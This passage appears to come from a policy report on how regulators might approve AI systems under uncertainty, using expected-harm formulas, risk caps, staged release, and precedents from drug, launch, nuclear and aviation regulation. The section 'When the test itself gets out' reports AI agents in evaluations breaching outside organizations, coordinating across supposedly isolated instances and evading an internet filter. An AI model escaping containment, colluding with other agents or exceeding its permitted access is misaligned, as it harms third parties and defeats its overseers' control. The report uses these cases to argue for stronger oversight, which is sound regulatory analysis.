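Updating on trial results works well for ordinary failures. Suppose experts think the failure rate of the safeguard in the variant of Application A is equally likely to be 1% or 12%. After 20 independent trials without a failure, the chance that the rate is 12% falls from 50% to about 9%. The average failure probability is then about 2%, so expected harm is roughly $98 million and approval is clearly worthwhile.

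We can learn almost nothing about a very unlikely catastrophe from the same method. If experts think the yearly chance of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million, a year without one lowers the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 49.9998%. The estimate still depends almost entirely on the experts' original judgment.

The estimate of expected harm also depends on how the experts' answers are combined. Jackson and colleagues recommend pooling them into a single probability distribution. Suppose eight of nine experts put the yearly chance of a 100 trillion dollar disaster at 1 in 10 million, and the ninth puts it at 1 in 100,000. A simple average gives 1.2 in a million, or 120 million dollars of expected harm a year, and the ninth expert's answer accounts for 93% of it. A geometric average, which is less sensitive to one extreme answer, gives about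 17 million dollars, roughly a seventh as much.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report by risk modelers, acknowledges that few experts understand both AI development and the dangers in question, and that formally consulting them is expensive. Language models can supply cheaper estimates, but these are unreliable in some respects.

How to resolve the dispute therefore depends on the harm. Estimates of fraud or ransomware are rough but usable, because new data can improve them. An estimate of extinction risk can help identify which assumptions matter, but it is too unreliable to justify approving or refusing a system by a narrow margin.

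### When to add a cap on catastrophe

A regulator could refuse any system that adds more than a set amount, such as 1 in a million a year, to the probability of a catastrophe, instead of putting a price on the catastrophe. A system would have to both meet this limit and pass the expected-harm test.

The cap can block a system whose expected benefits exceed its expected harm. Suppose a system brings 10 billion dollars in benefits a year and has a 3 in a million chance of causing a 100 trillion dollar disaster. Its expected harm is 300 million dollars, so refusing it gives up 9.7 billion dollars on average. Judged by expected value, refusal makes sense only if the disaster would cost more than about 3,300 trillion dollars.

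For extinction, that price is not extreme. Valuing 8 billion lives at 10 million dollars each gives 80,000 trillion dollars, without counting future generations. The same 3 in a million chance would then mean an expected loss of 240 billion dollars a year, far more than the benefit. People will disagree about the exact price, but a cap lets a regulator act without settling it. A cap is therefore easiest to defend for irreversible harm that would outweigh the benefits at any plausible price. It is much harder to defend for a disaster the world could recover from, because it could lead a regulator to refuse very valuable systems to avoid a smaller expected loss.

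A cap avoids the argument over price, but people can still disagree about the probability. In the example with nine experts, the simple average is just above 1 in a million and the geometric average is well below it, so the system could pass or fail depending on the formula. The regulator would have to choose the formula in advance and require a specific account of how the system could cause the catastrophe. Otherwise a single pessimist could block a system by naming a high number, or a developer could get one approved by finding optimistic experts.

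The cap should apply to the net change in risk, so that it doesn't rule out a system that prevents more catastrophes than it causes. It also needs a second limit on the total from all approved systems. The remaining risk from a system below the cap should still count as expected harm. A 1 in a million annual chance of a 100 trillion dollar loss is 100 million dollars of expected harm a year, which would cancel the entire net benefit of Application B.

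## Choose between refusal, limited release and full approval

Before making a final decision on an application, an official can order another test and keep the system off the market until the result arrives, approve the system while the test runs, or let only some customers use it. The best choice depends on how much the official would learn from the test and whether they could undo an approval.

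### What a three-month test is worth

Suppose a perfect test of each safeguard takes three months, benefit and harm build up evenly over the year, and the official can withdraw a system as soon as its safeguard fails the test.

For Application A, refusal is worth nothing and approval without a test loses 100 million dollars on average. The test adds two better options:

- Testing first is worth 270 million. The safeguard has a 90% chance of passing, and the system then brings 300 million in benefits over the remaining nine months.
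- Approving while testing is worth 245 million. The first three months lose 25 million on average, and the rest of the year is again worth 270 million.

For Application B, testing first is worth 120 million, which is 40% of 300 million. Approving while testing is worth 145 million, because it also gains 25 million on average in the first three months. Approving B without a test is worth 100 million.

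The break-even formula is now needed only to decide what to do during the three-month test. B meets the break-even condition, so it can be on the market while the test runs. A does not, so it has to wait, but refusing it permanently would forgo the value of the test, which is 270 million dollars for A compared with 45 million for B.

These figures assume that each safeguard stops either every attack or none. If everyone already knew that A's safeguard let through one attack in ten, the test would change nothing.

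Real tests make mistakes, and officials cannot always withdraw a system. The table shows how each problem changes the values, in millions of dollars.

| | A: test first | A: approve while testing | B: test first | B: approve while testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 270 | 245 | 120 | 145 |
| Test misses 20% of bad safeguards | 201 | 176 | 111 | 136 |
| Test also rejects 20% of good safeguards | 147 | 122 | 87 | 112 |
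| Perfect test, but withdrawal is impossible | 270 | −100 | 120 | 100 |

Even a mediocre test is worth having for A, as long as it passes all the good safeguards and catches more than about 22% of the bad ones. For B, a test that sometimes passes bad safeguards and sometimes fails good ones adds only 12 million dollars to the value of approving without a test, so the official should skip it if it costs more than that.

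The decision on B is reversed in the last row, where the official can't withdraw the system. Testing B first is then better than approving it during the test, even though B is worth approving on the evidence so far. Approving B during the test is better only if the official has at least a 44% chance of being able to withdraw it after a failure.

### Choices that nobody can undo

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained this reversal in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a natural area before anyone knows how valuable it will be to preserve. Development can't be undone, so waiting has an extra value because it keeps both choices open. They called this quasi-option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes.

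Approving application B today is worth 100 million dollars. Waiting three months would be worth 75 million if no test were coming, but the test adds 45 million, which is the quasi-option value. That brings the value of waiting to 120 million, so an official who can't undo an approval should not approve B today.

The argument fails if the official would learn nothing by waiting, and it is weaker if delay would reduce the benefit. If all of B's 400 million dollars came from helping with an epidemic in the next three months, testing first would be worth nothing.

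Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI across a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and a sector that has already switched may be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Before any disaster, a sector should switch when:

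yearly gain from switching > chance that the technology is disastrous × chance per year that the disaster arrives × chance that the sector can't switch back × loss if it can't

In the example, the first three probabilities on the right are 20%, 5% and 50%, so a sector that switches has a 0.5% chance of being trapped in a disaster in the first year. The sectors with the least to lose would lose the equivalent of 50 years of current output if trapped. Their expected loss is 0.5% of that, or 25% of a year's output, so even these sectors should switch at once only if the new technology is already more than 25% more productive.

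The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, and almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it.

Those timetables depend heavily on the inputs. The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, the kind of figure that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable for policy. The example also starts with two equally productive technologies, so nobody gains by switching on the first day. Under the model's equations, no sector should switch for about 18 years in the slower-growth case. An AI system that is already much more useful than what it replaces would justify an earlier start.

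The case for gradual adoption is stronger than the case for any particular timetable, but it holds only if the harm is at least partly irreversible and time will reveal whether the danger is real. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use could instead speed up learning or add to the risk. They also acknowledge that faster adoption may be best if regulation can prevent misuse, so a reliable safeguard is a reason to move faster.

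They also find that companies generally adopt the technology too fast when they bear only part of the damage, and sometimes in the wrong order, because the uses that most harm the public may do little damage to the companies. One remedy in the paper is to let low-harm sectors adopt freely and keep the others out until a set date. An approval official could copy this by approving a system for low-harm uses first.

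### The lives lost by waiting for better cars

Delaying approval can also kill people. Nidhi Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove their safety, and Kalra then studied with David Groves what happens if the public waits for that proof. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates yearly road deaths with and without self-driving cars. Users supply the assumptions, such as how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve, and the model does not predict which assumptions will come true.

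In *The Enemy of Good*, they used the model to compare two policies. One allows self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

- Cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020 and become about 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives in the United States.
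- Regulators make everyone wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. By 2070 these have saved 580,000 lives.

Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most of them. Kalra still thought the right policy was probably somewhere between the two, because one crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband had co-founded a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that neither he nor the company influenced the report.

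The reasoning applies well to some AI systems. A self-driving car that is 10% safer than a human driver saves lives from its first day, so delaying it leads to more deaths even if the car never improves. Application B is likewise worth approving before the test. Approving Application A would initially bring an expected loss, so it would be justified only if the resulting learning were valuable enough to make up for that loss.

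The case for releasing self-driving cars early carries over badly to AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Cars crash one at a time, and engineers can learn from each crash and fix the rest of the fleet. Early release saves 520,000 more lives by 2070 than late release. If it also added a 5.2% chance of a single disaster that killed 10 million people, the expected gain would disappear. If the disaster killed all 8 billion people, an added chance of about 1 in 15,000 would cancel the gain.

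Attackers are another reason for caution with AI systems. Cars improve with experience on the road, but releasing an AI system also lets attackers gain experience in attacking it.

### Release to some people first

A limited release can capture part of the benefit during a test. Suppose it keeps 60% of the benefit and 10% of the harm, as in the earlier example. A limited release of Application A is then worth $190 million a year, even though full approval would lose $100 million. Limiting the release for three months and then releasing A fully if the test succeeds is worth about $318 million, compared with $270 million if A is kept off the market during the test.

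For B, the same plan is worth 258 million dollars, compared with 145 million for full approval during the test. Part of this comes from a better choice after a failure. If B's safeguard doesn't work, a limited release is still worthwhile because its 240 million in benefits would outweigh 50 million in harm. If A's safeguard doesn't work, a limited release would lose 260 million a year, so the official should withdraw A.

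All of this depends on the limits removing a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. A limited release that kept 60% of A's benefit would have no net value if it also kept 48% of the harm. Nobody has measured these shares well, and the release-condition multipliers were based on guesses.

A trial without incidents can also make a system seem safer than it is. Vetted customers may reveal ordinary errors, but they have little reason to attack the safeguard. Suppose each user has a one-in-a-million chance per month of discovering a universal jailbreak. A three-month trial with 1,000 users then has only a 0.3% chance of finding one, while a public release to a million users has a 63% chance in the first month. Because an uneventful trial provides almost no evidence about this danger, a limited release needs a paid red team working alongside it.

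### Isotretinoin, an approval with an imperfect safeguard

The United States has decades of experience with a product that is safe enough only if a fallible safeguard works. Isotretinoin, which the FDA approved in 1982, treats severe acne very effectively but can cause life-threatening birth defects if taken during pregnancy. The safeguard is a set of controls to keep pregnant patients from taking the drug and other patients from becoming pregnant during treatment.

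The FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) describes how controls on the drug grew stricter as each version fell short. At first there were only label warnings and letters to doctors. In 1988 the manufacturer added education and consent forms, but data presented in 2000 showed that 36% of women of childbearing age had not taken a pregnancy test before treatment.

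The next scheme, called SMART, had doctors put a yellow sticker on each prescription to confirm that they had counseled and tested the patient. Well over 90% of prescriptions carried the sticker, but about 9% of the women who received a sticker said they had not had a pregnancy test. A regulator who counted stickers would have thought the safeguard was working much better than it was.

*What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* explains that SMART's limited success led the FDA to ask for a stricter program. That program, iPLEDGE, has operated fully since 2006 and registers every patient, prescriber and pharmacy. A pharmacist can't dispense the drug without authorization from the system, which requires a new negative pregnancy test every month for patients who can become pregnant. Each prescription covers at most 30 days, and prescribers and pharmacies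 must renew their certification every year.

Pregnancies continued. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* reports more than 4,600 between 2006 and 2017. The rate peaked at 0.65% in the first year, then settled at 0.3% to 0.5% a year. The paper also cites comparative data suggesting that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce fetal exposure compared with SMART.

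The manufacturers' joint group, IPMG, gives a more favorable account. Its *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023) puts the rate below 1 per 1,000 patients since 2017. It counts 184 pregnancies with actual or possible fetal exposure in the ten months to December 2021. It also counts at least 516 pregnancies since 2006 that the system detected before the patient received the drug. That total is probably too low, since doctors did not have to report such cases until December 2021, and it leaves out pregnancies that the counseling prevented.

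It is hard to tell how many pregnancies iPLEDGE's strict controls prevent. IPMG contrasts iPLEDGE with Canada's looser program, which had 24.9 pregnancies per 1,000 users. But *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* explains that this figure includes up to 42 weeks of follow-up, and that the rate during treatment was between 3.1 and 6.2 per 1,000. The iPLEDGE figure also counts only reported pregnancies. iPLEDGE may well prevent more pregnancies than Canada's program, but the comparison with 24.9 exaggerates the difference.

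The FDA has kept the drug on the market throughout. The chair of an advisory panel said in 2011 that "there will be failures no matter what you do", short of banning the drug. In 2023 the agency asked another panel which controls it could relax. One control made patients wait at least 19 days between pregnancy tests if they missed the deadline for collecting their first prescription. About 15% to 20% of patients who could become pregnant missed the deadline, and the wait had caught 12 pregnancies in nearly five years. Ken Katz, a dermatologist who voted to end the rule, accepted that some pregnancies would go undetected but told MDedge that "the burden is not matched by the benefit". Citeline's *Isotretinoin REMS Modifications Show How Advisory Panel Can Push FDA* reports that the FDA then agreed to five changes that eased the program.

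An AI regulator could follow the example of iPLEDGE, which replaced stickers on prescriptions for the acne drug isotretinoin with authorizations. It could require a system that refuses access until a customer has been checked, rather than accept a developer's statement that it has done the check. The regulator would also need to measure failures for years and be willing to tighten or loosen the conditions.

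The comparison is limited because isotretinoin harms one pregnancy at a time and regulators control every step between the factory and the patient. Few patients try to defeat the safeguard, although the FDA notes reports of patients falsifying home pregnancy tests. The drug's record supports approval with an imperfect safeguard when failures are limited and countable, but it is not a precedent for approving a system whose first failure could be a catastrophe.

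### When the test itself gets out

Several incidents in 2026 showed that an unapproved AI system can hurt people outside the laboratory, so testing a system before approving it may be less cautious than it looks.

In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside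 chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported.

The developers were also slow to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April. An official who relied on the developer to report a loss of containment would have heard about these incidents late.

So the official has to subtract the test's expected harm from its value. For Application B, a perfect test adds 45 million dollars. If it had a 1% chance of causing 5 billion dollars of damage elsewhere, the expected cost would be 50 million dollars and the test would not be worth running. Improving containment is usually more sensible than skipping the test, especially since the systems that most need testing may also be the best at escaping.

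Internal use needs the same scrutiny. Anterola and colleagues assumed that a model kept inside the company would do almost no cyber harm. That is reasonable if the danger comes from criminals who can't reach the model, but not if it comes from the model's own actions.

### Triggers for stepping in after approval

An official should decide before approval which events would lead to restrictions or withdrawal. Once people depend on a system and its developer is earning money from it, everyone involved has a reason to treat the first warning as an exception.

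Suppose A's developer improves the safeguard until only 2% of attacks get through, and the official approves. With 10,000 attacks a year, about 17 should succeed each month, compared with about 67 at the break-even rate of 8%. The official could set a trigger of 40 successful attacks in a month. A safeguard working as promised would almost never reach it, while one that had deteriorated until 8% of attacks got through would reach it nearly every month.

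This works only if the official knows about the attacks. If victims report a quarter of them, a leak rate of 8% produces about 17 reports a month, the same number the official expected from a safeguard that leaks 2%. The official therefore needs a second source, such as a survey of victims, to learn what share of attacks goes unreported. Victims often won't know whether an attack used the system, but the developer's logs can help establish that.

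Reports of failures can reveal attacks that nobody included in the original estimate. They also replace guesses about the number of attacks and the harm from each with data that the official can use for the next application. Near misses and the causes of failures are also worth reporting. But the official shouldn't collect everything. The FDA's reviewers questioned whether to keep gathering data on the outcomes of pregnancies exposed to the drug, since doctors already knew its effects and the registry lost touch with at least a third of cases.

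Counting incidents doesn't work for catastrophes, because even one is too many. The trigger for reconsidering approval has to be an earlier event, such as a published method that defeats every layer of the safeguard, the theft of the model, or an agent leaving its test environment. Clymer and colleagues (2024) recommend that auditors continuously check whether the developer's safety case still holds and revoke its certification if new evidence invalidates it.

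Clear triggers for withdrawal also help developers, because they can plan for them. A company that fears an arbitrary decision may not build the product at all. Gans (2024), a study of how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, cites a finding that patents on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

### Expiry dates, changes and withdrawal

Evidence about a safeguard goes out of date as attackers learn how to get around it. Putting an expiry date on the approval returns the burden of proof to the developer. Clymer and colleagues similarly propose approving a system for a limited period and reassessing it before any extension, as nuclear regulators do.

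The break-even probability can help set the renewal date. Suppose tests show that the safeguards in A and B both work on the day of approval, but each month there is a 2% chance for each system that someone finds a way to defeat its safeguard without being noticed. The chance that A's safeguard has failed reaches its 8% limit after about four months. For B, the chance takes more than six and a half years to reach its 80% limit. A single renewal period for every system would be far too long for A or needlessly short for B.

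To decide which changes should end an approval early, an official can ask whether a change, such as connecting the model to new tools or opening it to more customers, affects anything the original tests relied on. If it does, the developer should repeat those tests, and the official should compare the results with those of the system as first approved, because ten updates that each look minor could add up to a different system.

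Even a change of contractor can disrupt a safeguard. When iPLEDGE moved to a new operator in December 2021, many users couldn't get into their accounts and patients missed treatment. But the system was built to withhold the drug when the checks were incomplete. A filter that stops an AI system from answering when the filter breaks also deprives users of some benefit, but it avoids exposing the public to the full harm that could follow from letting everything through.

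The official also has to know how quickly a failed system could be withdrawn. Approving A while testing it was worth 245 million dollars, assuming immediate withdrawal if it failed. Each month of delay in withdrawing it would reduce that value by about 38 million, compared with 5 million for B. A developer can rehearse a shutdown before approval, including how hospitals or other essential users would manage without the system.

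A regulator can order a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model, but existing copies will keep working, so expiry dates and triggers have little effect on them. The official should therefore use the values for an approval that can't be undone, which means testing first for Application B.

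## Write the rule

A regulator who expects many applications needs a written rule so that officials treat similar systems alike and developers know what to prepare. Regulators of rockets, nuclear plants and aircraft have used numerical limits on risk for decades.

| Rule | Main limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| US space launch | 0.0001 expected casualties | One launch or one reentry |
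| US nuclear power | An increase of up to 1 in 100,000 a year in the chance of core damage, if the total stays below 1 in 10,000 | One change to a plant |
| US aviation | About 1 in a billion per flight hour | One kind of catastrophic failure |
| British nuclear power | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | A member of the public's risk of death |

### Rockets and their abort systems

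The launch rule is the closest match to Applications A and B, because many rockets also carry a safeguard that can fail, a flight safety system that ends the flight if the rocket strays off course. According to eCFR's *Subpart C—Safety Requirements* (as of August 2026), an operator may launch only if the expected number of public casualties is at most 0.0001, an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. The risk to any one member of the public must also be at most 1 in a million per launch.

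Suppose a rocket has a 5% chance of straying and would then cause 0.1 casualties on average if nobody stopped it. Without an abort system, the expected number of casualties is 0.005, which is 50 times the limit of 0.0001. An abort system that works 98% of the time brings the expected number down to exactly the limit, assuming that a successful abort hurts nobody.

But 98% would not be enough for this rocket. The operator must also calculate the average number of casualties a particular failure would cause if it happened, however unlikely it is. If the result is above 0.01, the abort system must be 99.9% reliable, with 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A less demanding design standard applies between 0.001 and 0.01, so a safeguard that has to prevent more harm must meet a stricter standard.

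The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024), explains that an operator can avoid this requirement by proving that the vehicle is reliable enough. SpARC, a committee that advised the agency on its launch rules, notes that the guidance equates such proof with 87,000 flights without a failure. The agency had licensed just over 900 launches and 54 reentries, so the exception has no practical use yet.

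SpARC also objects to a limit that ignores how likely a failure is. Even a very reliable spacecraft can exceed the limit because it flies over populated land on its way down, so operators routinely ask for waivers. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) reports that the FAA has proposed relaxing the requirement for vehicles that fall out of orbit naturally. Their operators could instead show that the vehicle would break up enough to make multiple casualties from a single event unlikely. An AI rule based only on the size of the harm would have the same flaw, because it would treat Application A the same whether its safeguard failed one time in ten or one time in a million.

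The operator does the calculations, using a method the agency accepts, and must account for all known sources of uncertainty. Two of the requirements would suit AI well:

- For a rocket with fewer than two flights, the operator must take into account the record of earlier rockets developed in similar circumstances. An AI developer with a new filter could likewise have to start from the failure record of similar filters.
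- After each flight, the operator must resolve any mismatch between the data and its earlier assumptions before flying again.

Launch operators have two advantages over AI developers. They can calculate where debris is likely to fall and how many people live there, and the debris cannot adapt to get around the abort system.

### Nuclear plants, aircraft and Britain's bands of risk

The US nuclear regulator's Regulatory Guide 1.174 (2018 revision) covers proposed changes to existing plants. The regulator will normally consider a change that raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than 1 in a million. It will consider an increase of up to 1 in 100,000 if the plant's total stays below 1 in 10,000, and it does not normally consider larger increases. The limits for a large, early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter.

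The plant's owner calculates the increase with a model of how equipment failures and human errors could combine. The owner compares average estimates with the limits, but must also examine what could make those estimates wrong. Even if the estimates are within the limits, the plant must also keep several layers of protection and adequate safety margins.

This guide addresses the problem of small increases in risk adding up by allowing smaller further increases at plants that are already risky. An AI regulator who copied it would need an estimate of the total risk from all approved systems and an agreed model of how failures lead to disaster, neither of which exists yet.

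In aviation, worse failures must be rarer. Under FAA guidance for large aircraft, a "major" failure should happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion. Each limit is 100 times stricter than the one before, so expected harm stays the same if each class of failure is also 100 times as harmful as the one before. In addition, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely that fault is.

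The manufacturer calculates these probabilities from the failure rates of parts, and the regulator checks the work. The ban on single faults gives some protection if the calculation is wrong. Software doesn't wear out as parts do, so the industry standard doesn't assign it a failure rate. Instead, the standard requires more rigorous development and testing as the consequences of an error get worse. These requirements depend on a precise specification of what the software should do, which nobody can write for a general-purpose AI model. The ban on single faults is easier to copy. An official could refuse Application A if one jailbreak would defeat every layer of its safeguard.

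British regulators set two limits on risk. For nuclear plants, Koessler and colleagues report that a member of the public's yearly risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and may skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The operator makes the estimate and defends it in a safety case. Requiring gross disproportion favors safety when the estimate is uncertain. Inspectors can also compare a plant with established good practice, but much less of this exists for AI safeguards.

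Limits on individual risk work well for a plant that mainly endangers its neighbors. But an AI system that gave everyone in Britain a 1 in a million yearly risk of death would kill about 70 people a year, even though each person's risk would be at the edge of "broadly acceptable". A rule for AI therefore also needs a limit on total harm.

Existing limits are also less well justified than their precision suggests. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Shipping regulators instead calculated how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, using company revenue to measure the benefit, and applied that ratio to ships.

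The four limits in the table don't rise with a project's benefits. Under a similar AI rule that capped expected harm at $350 million, Application B would pass and Application A would fail. But a system with $500 million in expected harm and $10 billion in benefits would also fail.

### How directly a risk limit should bind

A rule can make officials compare each system's estimated risk with a limit, or it can use the limit to decide which capabilities require stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies rely mainly on the second approach:

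1. Set a risk threshold.
2. Estimate which capabilities would push the risk above it, and what safeguards would bring the risk back down.
3. Make most decisions by testing for those capabilities.

In the cyber estimates from Anterola and colleagues, for example, a model that never completes the simulated attack on a company network adds 49.9 billion dollars of harm a year, and each success in ten attempts adds roughly another 3 billion. If a regulator's limit is 60 billion, a model with three successes is just below it and a model with four is above it. The regulator can therefore require stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds four or more times. Officials then only have to run the simulated attack on each new model, without estimating the cost of cybercrime again.

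Setting capability thresholds from a common risk limit also makes them comparable. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could cross OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks, which describes what a model can do, but not Google DeepMind's, which depends on how much harm the model adds.

Koessler and colleagues said that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. They suggested that exceeding a threshold could trigger further tests or a notice to the regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. Setting a threshold in advance prevents a company from deciding afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

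Work from 2025 and 2026 supports using risk estimates more directly for some harms. Murray and colleagues' method made it easier to express cyber risk in dollars. Levy and Perl go furthest. They would use a regulator's limit to decide whether a system passes, though not for deliberate attacks. But Anterola and colleagues did not support basing release decisions on risk estimates alone, and neither, on average, did the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed.

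A reasonable compromise is to base the decision on the limit when every plausible estimate falls on the same side of it. If the estimates fall on both sides, the developer should do more testing or accept a narrower release. The limit would then be binding for many cases of fraud and ransomware, where data can narrow the range of estimates. For biological weapons and loss of control, regulators would still have to rely mainly on capability thresholds.

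### A standard of proof that rises with the harm

A regulator who wants a simpler rule can turn the break-even formula into a scale. The safeguard must have at least a 50% chance of working if the potential harm is twice the benefit, 80% if it is five times, 90% if it is ten times and 99% if it is 100 times. Most applications will fall between two of these steps, so the rule must specify how to treat them. Application A, for example, has a potential harm 12.5 times its benefit, which puts it between the 90% and 99% steps.

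| Rule for a ratio between two steps | Standard for A | A with a 90% safeguard | A with a 95% safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the lower step | 90% | Approve, with an expected loss of $100 million | Approve, with an expected gain of $150 million |
| Use the exact formula | 92% | Refuse | Approve, with an expected gain of $150 million |
| Use the higher step | 99% | Refuse | Refuse, giving up $150 million |

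Using the lower step can lose far more money than using the higher one. If the benefit is 400 million dollars and the harm is just under 100 times as large, a 90% standard could allow an expected loss of almost 3.6 billion. At worst, using the higher step means refusing a system whose harm is just over ten times its benefit and whose safeguard falls just short of 99%. That gives up about 360 million, and a refusal can never give up more than the benefit. So a regulator who uses steps should round up, and let a developer use the exact figure if it submits a full estimate of the harm and benefit.

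Application B's harm is only 1.25 times its benefit, so its exact standard is 20%. If the rule never accepts less than 50%, the regulator must refuse B and give up an expected $100 million. Lawmakers may still want that minimum, because people could find it hard to trust a regulator who approves safeguards that will probably fail.

If the harm is smaller than the benefit, the formula requires no safeguard at all, but the ALARP rule would still require cheap precautions.

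### A model clause

The following clause combines these ideas. Its numbers are illustrations, and a legislature should set the real ones.

1. The developer must show that its system meets this rule. The regulator must refuse an application that lacks the results of any required test.
2. The developer must estimate the yearly benefit, the harm if the safeguard fails and the probability of failure. The estimate must cover a stated release condition and use the regulator's published baseline. An independent assessor chosen by the regulator must check it.
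3. The regulator may approve a system only if the benefit exceeds the expected harm. The regulator must use the average estimate of the failure probability if it could withdraw the system before most of the harm happened, and otherwise an upper bound with 95% confidence.
4. No system may add more than 1 in a million to the yearly chance of an event that kills a million people. All approved systems together may add no more than 1 in 100,000. The regulator must publish the capability thresholds and safeguards that it will use to apply these limits.
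5. The developer must take every further precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. It must report failures, and suspend the system if they exceed the number stated in the approval.
6. An approval lasts for a stated period, but ends early if a change to the system undermines the original tests. The regulator must review the baseline and the limits every year.

Application A fails paragraph 3 because its expected harm of 500 million dollars exceeds its benefit of 400 million. Its developer could apply again with a safeguard that has a 95% chance of working, or ask for the limited release described earlier, which is worth 190 million a year. If A has a capability listed in paragraph 4 and lacks the matching safeguard, the regulator must refuse it regardless of its benefit.

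Application B passes, because its expected harm is 300 million dollars. If the regulator couldn't withdraw it in time, the verdict would depend on how much testing the developer had done. Suppose the safeguard failed in 18 of 30 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 75% and the expected harm is 375 million, so B still passes. If it failed in 6 of 10 tests instead, the bound is about 85% and the expected harm is 425 million, so B fails. The observed failure rate is 60% in both cases, but the smaller number of tests leaves more room for error.

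Paragraph 5 could still require B's developer to do more. If another filter cost $50 million a year and raised the chance of success from 40% to 60%, it would prevent $100 million in expected harm, so the developer would have to add it.

A regulator should publish worked examples like these along with the rule. Jspace News reports that some launch applicants thought one FAA requirement called for two separate casualty calculations, while others thought it called for only one. The FAA's guidance didn't end the confusion, so the agency has proposed rewriting the requirement.

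### A limit on the total

Paragraph 4 limits the total risk because a limit on each application can't. If a regulator approves 50 systems and each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. For the overall chance to be 1%, each system's chance would have to be about 1 in 5,000.

The launch rule has no such total, so the public's risk could rise with the number of operations even if every operator obeyed the same limit. If every operation used its whole allowance, the 204 that the FAA authorized in fiscal 2025 would cause 0.02 expected casualties. Walsh, in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*, reports an agency forecast of 507 operations a year by 2036, which would raise the figure to 0.05. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* reports a Transportation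 Department forecast of 10,000 a year by 2035, which would raise it to one, about fifty times the 2025 figure.

According to SpARC, the FAA raised the idea of a yearly risk budget for the whole industry. Each mission's limit would depend on its capability, such as how much mass it could carry to orbit. Some committee members were intrigued, but the committee did not agree on any approach.

An AI regulator could set a limit for each system by dividing a yearly total, as aviation did for aircraft failures. The designers of aviation's one-in-a-billion limit started with a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them. An AI regulator would have to guess how many systems will apply.

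Equal shares also ignore benefits. Suppose two systems would each use the last 1 in a million of the allowance, and one brings 100 million dollars in benefits while the other brings 10 billion. If the regulator approves whichever applies first, the public could lose 9.9 billion dollars in benefits. The regulator could avoid this by considering applications in batches and comparing their benefits per unit of risk.

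Expired approvals should free up room, except for open-weight models, whose copies stay in use.

### Ways around the rule

A developer can pass by understating its estimates. If the probability of a biological attack is the product of five stages and the developer reduces each stage's probability by a fifth, the total falls by about two-thirds. Each change might look like an honest difference of opinion. Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors estimate each stage, so that nobody can adjust the estimates to reach a desired total. Regulators can also check estimates against experience. The launch rule, for example, requires results that are consistent with past accidents and tests, or more cautious.

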